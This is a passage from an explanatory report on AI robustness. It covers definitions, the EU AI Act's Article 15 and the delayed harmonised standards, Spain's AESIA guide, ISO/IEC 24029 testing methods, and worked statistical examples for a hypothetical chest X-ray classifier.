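The draft partly reflects this, since it describes robustness as building on existing performance. Freiesleben and Grote likewise think an analysis of robustness only makes sense once a model generalises well enough. Both positions imply that a system must reach a minimum level of performance before anyone measures how far that performance drops. A minimum of, say, 85% accuracy on clean images would exclude the steady 60% classifier but not the program that always answers "healthy", which scores 92%. The requirement therefore also has to cover a suitable measure, such as the false negative rate.

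### Is a system robust if it hands over to a person?

The EU expert group wants systems to have a fallback plan. For example, the X-ray classifier could pass very grainy images to a radiologist. Such a plan can count as robustness under the 2025 draft, which allows organisational as well as technical measures and gives handing over control to an operator as an example. Testers may then examine how well the system detects unusual inputs instead of how well it classifies them.

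A system can be robust even if the model within it is not. The model here is not robust, because it reads grainy images no better than before, but the system, which includes the radiologist's part in the procedure, may be robust. The override that the OECD asks for is a weaker safeguard, because stopping a failing system does not get the task done.

Handing images over can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Suppose the classifier passes 300 of the 1,000 grainy images to someone else, including 180 of the 210 it would have got wrong. It gets 670 of the remaining 700 right, or about 96%, which is higher than its accuracy on clean images. A classifier that handed over every image would make no mistakes, but it would be as useless as the program that always answers "healthy".

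Freiesleben and Grote mention a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had matched certified ophthalmologists during its development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor lighting. Declining to grade a bad photograph is better than guessing, but someone still has to examine those patients.

A handover can preserve performance only if the system detects the problem, which tampering makes difficult. Freiesleben and Grote describe an attack in which noise too faint for people to see makes a model classify harmless moles as malignant with high confidence. A system that hands over only when its confidence is low would not hand over such a case. A radiologist must also be available in time and able to read the image, and testing the detector alone covers neither condition. It therefore seems fair to call a system robust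 because of a handover only if the test includes the people who receive the cases.

### Robustness of what, and to what?

The difficulties so far arise because "robust" looks like a description of one thing, when it really describes a relationship. Freiesleben and Grote break this relationship into four parts:

- The *target* is what should stay stable, such as the classifier's accuracy.
- The *modifier* is what changes, such as the amount of grain.
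- The *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, such as every level of grain up to that of the hospital's oldest scanner.
- The *tolerance* is how much the target may change.

A target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. In symbols, where $T$ is the target, $M$ the modifier, $D_M$ the domain and $\alpha_T$ the tolerance:

$$d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M$$

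The expression $do(M)=m$ means setting the modifier to the value $m$, for example by adding a certain amount of grain. The function $d_T$ measures the distance between the target before and after this change. For the X-ray classifier, the distance is 13 percentage points at the level of grain in the company's test. The classifier is robust if the hospital tolerates 15 points and lighter grain does no more damage, but not if the hospital tolerates only 10. Freiesleben and Grote suggest that a clinical tool should have a much lower tolerance than a program that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

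The words "for all" make this a worst-case definition. If the modifier is the scanner and the domain contains 20 scanners, one bad scanner is enough to make the model not robust, however rarely the hospital uses it. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with estimates of uncertainty, which give unlikely conditions less weight. The distance in the formula also ignores whether performance rises or falls. Read strictly, the definition implies that if a new scanner raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, accuracy was not robust to the new scanner. The performance drop in the ISO/IEC draft avoids this problem because it counts only losses.

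The target of robustness can also be a model's explanations rather than its performance. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. Freiesleben and Grote report that these maps can stay much the same when the model itself changes. This kind of robustness is undesirable because the map then reveals little about the particular model it is supposed to explain.

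*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) turns the same idea into two questions for people who assess systems: which aspect of performance must remain stable ("robustness of what"), and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). The answer to the first depends on the product. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful content as possible, even if it also blocks some harmless videos. A shop's theft detector may raise false alarms if that helps it catch most thieves. The two products therefore need different measures, and a test that tracked only overall accuracy could miss the failure that matters. On the second question, Recital 75 of the EU's AI Act mentions errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations, but a tester has to be more specific.

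Tamponi and colleagues add that the answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For example, noise in a photograph and typing errors in a sentence require different tests.

### Two medical classifiers and two different tests

Tamponi and colleagues illustrate their argument with two image classifiers that help to diagnose disease. Both are convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model. One analyses microscope slides of kidney tumours, and its developers tested it against deliberate attacks. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers tested it on patients from another country.

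The kidney study comes from *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), by Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues. They trained the network to sort tumours into three subtypes, using slides from 897 patients in a public cancer archive, and tested it on slides from 249 patients from Aachen, Germany. They scored it by AUROC, which measures how well a model separates categories, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than chance. The network scored 0.960 on the Aachen slides, but one common type of attack, applied at three increasing strengths, lowered the score to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429. Human observers could see the alterations only at more than 100 times the highest of these strengths.

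The tuberculosis model learned from X-rays taken in Shenzhen, China. *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* reports that it scored 0.85 on the same kind of measure when tested on images from its own collection, and 0.70 on images from a US collection. Part of this drop may be due to the labels, which changed along with the patients. The Chinese images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the US images were labeled for features associated with the disease, so the score could fall even if the model read both sets equally well.

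The kidney network shows that a model's robustness depends on the kind of change it faces. It performed well on slides from a hospital outside its training archive but failed under alterations too faint to see, so reporting either result alone would be misleading. The type of model also mattered. A vision transformer, a newer design, started at almost the same score, 0.958, and fell only to 0.827 under the strongest of the three attacks. Vision transformers are not immune to attack, however. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes attacks that exploit the way they combine information from across an image.

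Tamponi and colleagues conclude that the two classifiers need different tests, since tampering is a plausible risk for digital slides while the X-ray model has to cope with new populations. The comparison shows that the tests differed, but it is less convincing evidence that they had to, because each research team tested the risk it had set out to study. Someone could tamper with an X-ray for an insurance claim, and a kidney clinic may well receive slides stained by a different laboratory. A hospital would have good reason to ask for both tests on both products.

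### What precision costs

If robustness is a relationship between a target and a set of changes, a system can be called robust only with reference to both. A truthful supplier therefore has to be specific, stating for example that accuracy falls from 92% to 79% when the images contain a stated amount of grain. Such a result is harder to advertise than a simple "robust" label, and harder to compare with a competitor's result for a different perturbation.

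*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion formally, arguing that a robustness claim is incomplete unless it specifies both the mix of tasks and the set of changes. The paper also presents a theorem that rules out guarantees over an unrestricted set of changes, but the proof works only for guarantees that allow no failures. A guarantee that permits failure on 5% of tasks can still hold after a change that harms 1% of them. The point about incomplete claims does not depend on the theorem, and it is right, because nobody can check a robustness claim without knowing the mix of tasks and the set of changes.

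A precise definition of robustness also gives power to whoever chooses its details. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that all robustness analysis relies on human decisions. Even randomly generated perturbations come from a range that people have defined, and that range only approximates real-world conditions. A supplier who picks a narrow domain and a generous tolerance can make almost any product count as robust. Tamponi and colleagues want detailed standards for particular fields partly because general ones leave room for arbitrary choices.

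The hardest problem to fix in a definition that requires a stated domain is that it cannot cover changes nobody anticipated. NIST wants robust systems to cope with unanticipated uses, and few mortgage lenders would have listed the pandemic in IBM's example as a perturbation. Testers can widen the domain as they learn of new failures, and designers can make the system hand over unfamiliar cases, provided that it recognises them. Even with both steps, a supplier cannot prove before the product goes on sale that it meets NIST's broader aim.

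## What does European law require, and which standards will spell it out?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to be robust. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the company or other body that supplies the system. The article sets no minimum level of robustness and no method for measuring it. The EU expects a harmonised standard to supply that detail, but none has been finished yet.

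### What Article 15 requires

The first paragraph of the article, quoted in full in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout its life cycle. A good test result before launch is not enough. Suppose the company that sells the X-ray classifier releases an update that still gets 920 of the 1,000 clean images right, but fewer of the grainy ones than the 790 it managed before. Its accuracy is unchanged but its robustness has fallen, so the company may be breaking paragraph 1 even though the 92% on its brochure is still true.

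Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities, which specialise in measurement. The duty is light, because the Commission only has to do this "as appropriate" and need not adopt any particular method.

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, especially those that come from contact with people or other systems. One example is hospital software that crops the edges off X-rays. The paragraph suggests technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. These plans resemble the fallback plan that the EU expert group asked for in 2019.

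Recital 75 describes such a plan, with mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or goes outside "certain predetermined boundaries". Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but do not create duties on their own. For the X-ray classifier, the boundary could be a maximum amount of grain. Choosing that maximum would be hard, because a strict limit would leave the radiologists with little help and a loose one would let the classifier keep giving unreliable results.

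The recital also lists "unexpected situations" next to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but paragraph 4 leaves them out. The omission might matter when the classifier moves to a hospital with older patients and different scanners, where nothing is faulty. A lawyer could argue that the mismatch is an "inconsistency", or could rely on paragraph 1, which requires consistent performance. Both readings seem plausible to a non-specialist, but it is odd that a problem as familiar as distribution shift has no obvious place in the binding text.

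The rest of paragraph 4 covers systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Their outputs can end up in the data they later learn from, creating a feedback loop. Suppose the X-ray classifier retrains every month on the hospital's records, including diagnoses that radiologists made with its help. If it often misses pneumonia in older patients and the radiologists often follow it, the records will describe some of those patients as healthy, and the next version will learn to miss more of them. Checking its accuracy against the same records would not reveal the problem. Providers must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and deal with any that remain.

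### Attacks count as cybersecurity

Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers tampering. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It names threats specific to AI, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act thus separates grain from deliberate alterations, roughly as NIST does.

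The two paragraphs also differ in how much they require. Protection against attacks has to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", whereas resilience to accidents has to be as great as possible. Taken literally, the second requirement is hard to reconcile with paragraph 1, which asks only for an appropriate level of robustness. It could also be self-defeating, since a classifier can become more resilient by handing more images to radiologists. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions that they think earlier research had largely neglected.

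Providers can sometimes meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, but not its robustness requirement, by complying with another law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, and high-risk AI systems that fulfil its essential requirements count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as their declaration of conformity covers it.

### No measure and no threshold

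Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the classifier's fall from 92% to 79% on grainy images is acceptable. Article 15 does not specify whether the company had to test for grain, whether accuracy or the false negative rate is the right measure, or how large a drop is too large. It contains no acceptance threshold, a limit fixed before a test that the result must meet. Tamponi and colleagues call the provisions vague for this reason.

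The vagueness is at least partly deliberate. The Act covers uses including school grading, law enforcement and medical devices, and no single figure would suit them all. A figure in the law would also be hard to correct. Even the amendment that postponed the Act's deadlines took eight months from proposal to publication, according to dates given by the law firm Cooley.

### When the duty applies

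Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for employment decisions, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 without changing the wording of Article 15. The later date would probably apply to the X-ray classifier, because EU law generally treats diagnostic software as a medical device.

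Some products will have longer to comply. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a given type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The company could therefore launch its classifier in July 2028 and keep selling it for years. An awkward side effect is that redesigning the classifier to cope better with grain might count as a significant change and make all the requirements apply to it. Cooley lists a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

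The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to supervise compliance.

### The missing standard

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission. For AI, the Commission sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, whose joint committee drafts the text and has to reach consensus on it. The Commission then assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply only after this citation. Providers may choose another route, but then they have to demonstrate compliance themselves.

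The document also has to contain requirements. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's in-house science service, explains that guidance and recommendations alone cannot give a presumption of conformity. That seems to rule out the 2021 part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which Tamponi and colleagues describe as a generic overview of ways to assess neural networks, even though CEN and CENELEC have adopted it as a European document.

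The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The Joint Research Centre had already reported in 2024 that committees were struggling to agree on what the new standards should cover.

Robustness and accuracy were originally going to share a document, prEN 18229-2, the second part of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework" ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, describes the document's contents as high-level requirements for all sectors, plus a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications. DIN also lists a draft of this combined document, dated January 2027.

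The project was then split in two. According to DIN, work began on 4 August 2026 on a separate Part 4 for accuracy and a Part 5 for robustness. DIN's project page for Part 5 shows no draft, so the old combined text has been drafted but the new robustness standard apparently has not. The new text will presumably reuse some of the old one. Separating the two subjects is sensible. *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, a call for experts from StandICT.eu, shows that the Commission had requested accuracy and robustness as separate items. Separate documents will also make it harder for a supplier to pass off a good accuracy figure as evidence of robustness.

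Work on a standard for attacks is further along. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists a June 2026 draft of prEN 18282, a cybersecurity standard that covers adversarial examples and aims to set objective criteria for whether a protective measure is good enough. A different working group is writing it, so the X-ray company will need one document for grain and another for tampering. The Joint Research Centre had asked for close coordination between the two subjects.

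By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the AI Act was in place, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which covers the provider's organisation and procedures. A company that follows the standard can show that it runs its testing in an orderly way, but this gives no presumption that the classifier copes with grain.

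The gap also keeps some manufacturers from using a cheaper way to comply. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products, without an outside body, if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendments, manufacturers whose products contain high-risk AI can use this option only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Robustness is one of those requirements, so these manufacturers cannot use the option until someone publishes a standard or substitute specification that covers it.

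### Spain's guide in the meantime

To help providers while they wait, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), produced a guide to robustness with participants in the country's regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to revise it as the standards and the law developed. The version of 10 December 2025 still names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing robustness, which is out of date since the split.

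AESIA treats robustness largely as preserving accuracy. A system should remain as accurate throughout its life as it was in testing, particularly on inputs that were absent from its training data but belong to its intended domain, the range of inputs and conditions it is designed to handle. The system should also detect when it is outside that domain. If nobody can adequately guarantee its robustness, it has to be able to stop in a controlled way.

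The guide divides the assessment into six steps:

1. the life cycle
2. the selection of metrics
3. validation and verification
4. efficiency
5. performance
6. monitoring

Choosing metrics before testing is good practice, because a provider who chooses them afterwards can pick the ones that make the product look best. Providers are responsible for most of the work, but AESIA also expects deployers to take technical and organisational measures.

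One of its worked examples is a system that detects false reports. According to the risk analysis, a few particular words might cause the system to misclassify a report, and the worst mistake is to label a genuine complaint false, since nobody would then handle it properly. Testers select equal numbers of true and false reports and make new versions of each, changing 5% of the words at random using a broad list of ordinary Spanish words. The system should respond to the altered reports much as it did to the originals.

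The test is easy to run and repeat, and it follows from a specific risk, which is not true of many robustness tests. But random substitutions produce sentences that nobody would write. Real complainants misspell words, leave things out and use regional expressions, and a detector could cope with the random words and still fail on those. Some substitutions will also change what a report means, in which case a different answer may be correct. And, as with the program that always answers "healthy", we learn little from stability unless we also know the detector's accuracy on the original reports.

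AESIA also acknowledges that the result of any local test of this kind applies only to the input tested. A classifier that still recognises a car after one photograph is rotated by five degrees might fail with another photograph, so the guide recommends making these tests as extensive as possible.

In its example of an insulin pump controlled by AI, small changes in the input must never push the dose outside the manufacturer's recommended limits. The threshold comes from medicine. No comparable limit exists for false reports, so the provider has to set one.

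### General or sector-specific standards?

This difference between the pump and the false-report detector is central to a dispute over how detailed the European standards should be. Tamponi and colleagues argue that general (or "horizontal") standards, which apply to every kind of AI system, leave too much to providers, because the perturbations worth testing vary so much. A system that reads CT scans may need to withstand changes in scanner, patient size and radiation dose. Resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may hardly matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. If a standard only calls for testing "relevant" perturbations, each provider decides which ones are relevant.

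They don't expect the rest of the ISO/IEC 24029 series to solve this. Its planned third part should add tests and metrics, but one document is unlikely to cover so many contexts, and the series deals only with neural networks. They also point out that the Commission, in its request, recognises the need to account for different sectors and to write specific standards where appropriate.

Under this layered proposal, general standards would set shared principles and vocabulary. Standards for particular domains would then identify the main risks, link them to stages in a system's life, and guide providers towards suitable tests. A repository would hold benchmarks, sandbox results and good practice, and could be updated far more quickly than a formal standard. Providers could propose new methods for it and share what they had learned.

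In its brief, the Joint Research Centre argues for starting with general requirements. It doubts that a standard can prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system or list every technique for achieving it. But a standard can set criteria for selecting measures of robustness, require them to fit the system's intended use and risks, and define the conditions under which testers must assess the system. A small number of core standards would do this for all sectors, with more specific ones where necessary. The Centre warns that too many requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they were abstract, and it wants clear rules partly to help small companies.

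Both positions accept general and specific layers, but they disagree about how much the general layer can achieve by itself. If two companies sell X-ray classifiers, a good general standard would require each to explain why it tested a certain amount of grain and why it set its threshold where it did, which would expose a lazy choice. But one company could still justify light grain and the other heavy grain, and a hospital could not compare their results. Only a standard for chest X-rays, or something similarly narrow, could require them to use the same images and the same grain.

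However, the committee has already missed two deadlines for the general standards. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal, reports that the committee is developing 35 standards, and a separate robustness standard for each high-risk use would add many more. It seems reasonable to finish the general standard first, as long as it requires providers to justify their choices, and to write detailed ones only for fields where buyers compare similar products or mistakes are especially dangerous, both of which are true of medical imaging.

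Some of these requirements are moving into sector-specific law. The 2026 regulation largely removes AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements and requires the Commission to add equivalent ones to the machinery rules by August 2028. For other regulated products, including medical devices, the Commission can limit how Article 15 applies where the product's own law protects people at least as well. It must adopt the detailed rules for doing so by 2 August 2027, so the X-ray company cannot yet be sure which law will govern its classifier's robustness.

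### Who writes the standards?

Standards committees will choose many of the perturbations and thresholds. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the bodies writing AI standards are heavily skewed towards the technology industry, and that companies are drafting the rules for their own products behind closed doors.

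The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which asked how the Commission makes sure that CEN and CENELEC develop AI standards in an open, inclusive and accountable way. In a later letter, the Ombudsman explained that the EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but has not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

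On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act.

Companies belong on these committees because they know how their systems fail, which other participants often don't. The Commission's request also called for measures to bring in small businesses and civil society. But a finished robustness standard would show only the threshold the committee chose. Without the minutes, a patients' group could not find out whether anyone had proposed a stricter one, or who had opposed it. The same concern applies to the repository that Tamponi and colleagues propose, since the providers who contribute test methods would have an interest in methods that their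 own products pass.

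## How is robustness tested with noisy, rare or unfamiliar inputs?

Testers usually measure a system's performance on ordinary inputs and again under changed conditions, then compare the difference with a limit they set beforehand. The draft third part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), sets out a procedure for doing this. ISO/IEC closed voting on the draft on 28 April 2026 but still lists it as a project, so details may change. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) already cites all three parts of the series.

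### Three families of methods

ISO/IEC's 2021 overview sorts methods for assessing robustness into three groups. *Statistical methods* measure performance on chosen test data and check whether it reaches a target. *Formal methods* prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in some range. *Empirical methods* rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement.

For the X-ray classifier, a statistical test would count the correct answers on 1,000 grainy images. A formal method might prove that brightness changes below a certain size cannot alter the answer for a particular image. In an empirical test, radiologists could use the classifier on a ward for a month and judge whether it behaved acceptably. Unlike the statistical test, which another team could rerun on the same images with the same result, the month on the ward cannot be repeated. ISO/IEC recommends combining the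 three families of methods, since each covers only part of robustness.

The 2025 draft deals with the statistical family.

### Before the test

Developers first describe the intended domain by listing its attributes and their limits. The second part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), gives the example of a face detector that needs faces at least 40 pixels wide and high, with more than 70% of the face visible. The X-ray company might specify frontal chest images of adults, taken standing up, from digital scanners above a certain resolution. ISO/IEC points out that without such limits, a network could fully meet or completely fail the goal of being "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained", depending on which inputs the testers pick.

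Next, the developers name the perturbations and justify the type, variability and intensity of each. They can work from the top down, by breaking the domain into conditions such as scanner type, patient position and exposure, or from the bottom up, by collecting failures from the field and looking for causes they had missed. The draft recommends the top-down approach at the start of a project, when there are no field data yet. Even two scans of the same patient differ, because the patient moves slightly or the scanner's software adds noise. Radiologists and scanner technicians will know many such changes that programmers would miss. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends involving domain experts this early when the assessment depends on their judgement.

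The developers must then set an acceptance threshold for each property they plan to test and document their reasons. The draft requires them to do this before the assessment. Otherwise, a company that had seen its classifier lose six points could easily justify a threshold of eight.

The guidance weakens this safeguard in two ways. Under the draft, developers who set no threshold at the start can set one during development, in light of a baseline performance evaluation. In the 2021 workflow, testers who miss their objective return to an earlier step, where they may change the metrics or plan new tests. They can have good reasons for going back, such as a badly designed test. But a company could also keep revising the test until its product passed, so a buyer should ask how many versions of the test there were.

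During the test, the draft requires testers to examine each perturbation separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. Testers have to be selective because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten perturbations at five intensities each need 50 tests on their own, but 1,125 in pairs. For the X-ray classifier, it would make sense to start by combining grain and low contrast, since an ageing scanner may well produce both. The classifier could cope with either one alone but fail when they occur together.

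### Inside and outside the intended domain

The draft distinguishes robustness within the intended domain from robustness outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices, a cheap microphone and a corrupted audio file are unusual conditions within that domain. Technical terms borrowed from English are also within it, because they are part of the language even though they are rare and sound unlike other German words. Tests of these cases measure *in-domain robustness*.

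Austrian German differs in vocabulary and pronunciation, so it lies outside the recogniser's domain. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers measures its *out-of-domain robustness*. The test does not commit the makers to a product that works in Austria, but the results would show Austrian customers what to expect.

Inputs can also count as out-of-domain when each one is familiar but their proportions have changed. Suppose the makers designed the recogniser for equal numbers of men and women, and a customer uses it where 80% of speakers are men. If it performs better for one sex, its overall performance will differ from the advertised figure.

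The boundary of the intended domain depends on how the company describes its product. If the X-ray company names one hospital's scanners as the domain, a second hospital is outside it, and a poor result there is useful information but not a defect. If the brochure mentions "chest X-rays of adults", the second hospital is inside the domain, and the same result is a defect. Suppliers therefore have a reason to define the domain narrowly in the technical file and broadly in advertising.

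### What the system should do when the input changes

Both the 2023 standard and the 2025 draft list four properties that testers can examine.

- *Stability* is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. A little grain should not turn "healthy" into "pneumonia".
- *Sensitivity* is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. Testers may require the classifier's confidence to move by no more than a set amount when the image gets slightly darker.
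- *Relevance* is how much each part of the input influences the output compared with the other parts. A classifier that relies on the hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, and not on the lungs, may fail wherever the stamp is different.
- *Reachability* is whether an AI agent acting in an environment can get into a given set of states, such as a warehouse robot hitting a shelf.

In the published ISO/IEC standard, a note on sensitivity contradicts the definition. According to the note, a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output when the change in the input is informative. The 2022 draft said "more likely", so this looks like an editing error, but a tester who relied on the note would get sensitivity backwards.

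Relevance is the hardest of the four to quantify, because a person has to judge whether the parts of the image that influenced the result were the right ones. ISO/IEC warns that each such analysis is valid for only one input, and that generalising from a few of them amplifies the interpreter's bias. To test reachability, testers have to run whole sequences of actions, because each action changes what the agent meets next. There are so many possible sequences that a statistical test can easily miss a dangerous one. Reachability does not apply to the X-ray classifier, because it reads each image separately.

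### Drops, failure rates and probabilities

The draft describes several ways to measure robustness. The simplest is the performance drop, which is the difference between a system's results on the same measure in ordinary and in changed conditions. To calculate it, testers need to know the correct answer for every input. If the drop is below the threshold, the system counts as robust in that respect.

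In a *targeted test*, testers instead change an input in a specific way and check whether the system responds correctly. The result is a failure rate, the share of test cases in which it does not. The draft's example is CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software by Ribeiro and colleagues. To test stability, a program swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to the end of a message, and checks whether the output changes. To test sensitivity, it adds a positive phrase to a review and checks that the software does not become much less confident that the review is positive. Spain's test of a false-report detector works similarly, by swapping 5% of the words.

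Targeted tests take little work because the tester only compares two outputs, so nobody has to label the data. But comparing outputs doesn't show whether either is correct, so a system that gives the same wrong answer twice passes.

A third approach estimates the probability of a violation. Testers might generate 10,000 random patterns of grain for a single X-ray and count how often the answer changes. If it never does, they can be 95% confident that the true probability is below about 0.03% (three divided by the number of trials). This is enough for many purposes, but random trials find failures that occur once in a million cases only slowly.

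One of the techniques in the draft, multi-level splitting, reaches an estimate faster. The program keeps the patterns that bring the classifier closest to changing its answer, generates variations on them, and repeats. If a tenth of the patterns pass each of six stages, the estimated probability of a changed answer is one in a million. The testers compare this estimate with a critical probability they fixed in advance. The search may have missed a whole region of dangerous inputs, so the estimate doesn't provide the guarantee that a proof would.

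The draft also suggests looking at the model's uncertainty, and treats consistently low uncertainty as a sign of a more robust system. This seems the weakest of its measures, because a model can be confident and wrong, as in the attack on mole images that Freiesleben and Grote describe.

### The X-ray classifier on grainy images

In the company's earlier test, which used heavy grain, the classifier got 790 of the 1,000 images right. Suppose the company now adds lighter grain to the same clean images, and the classifier gets 860 right. It gets 75 images wrong that it got right without grain, and 15 right that it previously got wrong. Accuracy falls from 92% on the clean images to 86%.

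Another 1,000 images would have given a slightly different result, so the company should also calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The data are paired, meaning that each grainy image has a clean counterpart. Let $n$ be the number of images, $b$ the number that went from right to wrong and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. The drop and its approximate interval are then

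$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

With $n=1000$, $b=75$ and $c=15$, this gives

$$0.060 \;\pm\; 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{90-3.6}}{1000} \;\approx\; 0.060 \pm 0.018$$

The drop is therefore 6.0 points, with an interval of about 4.2 to 7.8. On the same evidence, the classifier would fail if the largest allowed drop were 5 points and pass if it were 8, so the threshold needs a justification as well as a date.

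Under the draft's rule, testers compare only the measured drop with the threshold and ignore the interval. The classifier would therefore also pass a threshold of 6.5 points, although the true drop could well be 7. The 2021 ISO/IEC overview more sensibly includes a statistical test in the decision. One strict version would require the whole interval to lie below the threshold, and the classifier would pass at 8 points but not at 6.5. The choice of rule matters most for small tests. If 15 of 200 answers got worse and 3 got better, the same proportions as before, the drop would still be 6.0 points but the interval would run from 1.9 to 10.1.

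The company must also record the results image by image. If it kept only the totals, 920 and 860, it would have to treat the two sets as unrelated, and the interval would widen to between 3.3 and 8.7 points. The classifier would then not clearly pass even the 8-point threshold.

A targeted stability test on the same images counts every changed answer. The classifier has only two possible answers, so each change turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. There were 90 changes, a failure rate of 9.0%. The performance drop is smaller because the 15 changes from wrong to right offset 15 of the changes from right to wrong. A company with a limit of 8 on both measures would pass on performance drop and fail on stability.

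One intensity of grain is not enough to describe how the classifier behaves. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) proposes "robustness curves", which show how a network's error grows as the noise gets stronger. It also calculates a confidence interval from repeated random draws of noise. This interval accounts for chance variation between noise patterns, which the formula above leaves out, because a different pattern of equally heavy grain would change different answers. The X-ray company has three points on such a curve so far: 92% with no added grain, 86% with light grain and 79% with heavy grain.

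### The X-ray classifier at a second hospital

The company then tests the classifier on 1,000 images from a second hospital, and the classifier gets 790 right. Its accuracy is 79%, a drop of 13 points, which is the same drop as with heavy grain.

These images show different patients, so they have no clean counterparts and the paired formula does not apply. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two accuracies and $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the numbers of images, the interval is

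$$(p_1-p_2) \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

which gives a range of about 10.0 to 16.0 points. The classifier fails both the 5-point and the 8-point threshold by a wide margin.

The cause of the drop is harder to identify. When the company adds grain to an image, only the grain changes, but the second hospital differs from the first in its scanners, its patients' ages and how common pneumonia is. Some of the drop might come from the mix of sick and healthy patients, as with the speech recogniser and its male speakers. The false positive and false negative rates at each hospital would help to show whether it does.

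The second hospital's images may also be inherently harder to read. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, gives the example of software that counts heads of wheat in photographs from different regions. Dense fields are harder for any model, including one trained on them, so comparing European and North American fields can overstate the effect of unfamiliarity. *WILDS* addresses this by training a second model on a mixture that includes some of the new data, then testing both models on the rest of it. If a classifier trained partly on the second hospital's X-rays still did poorly there, unfamiliarity would explain little of the 13 points. Patients are affected either way, but the cause determines whether collecting more training images is likely to help.

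### ImageNet-C and WILDS

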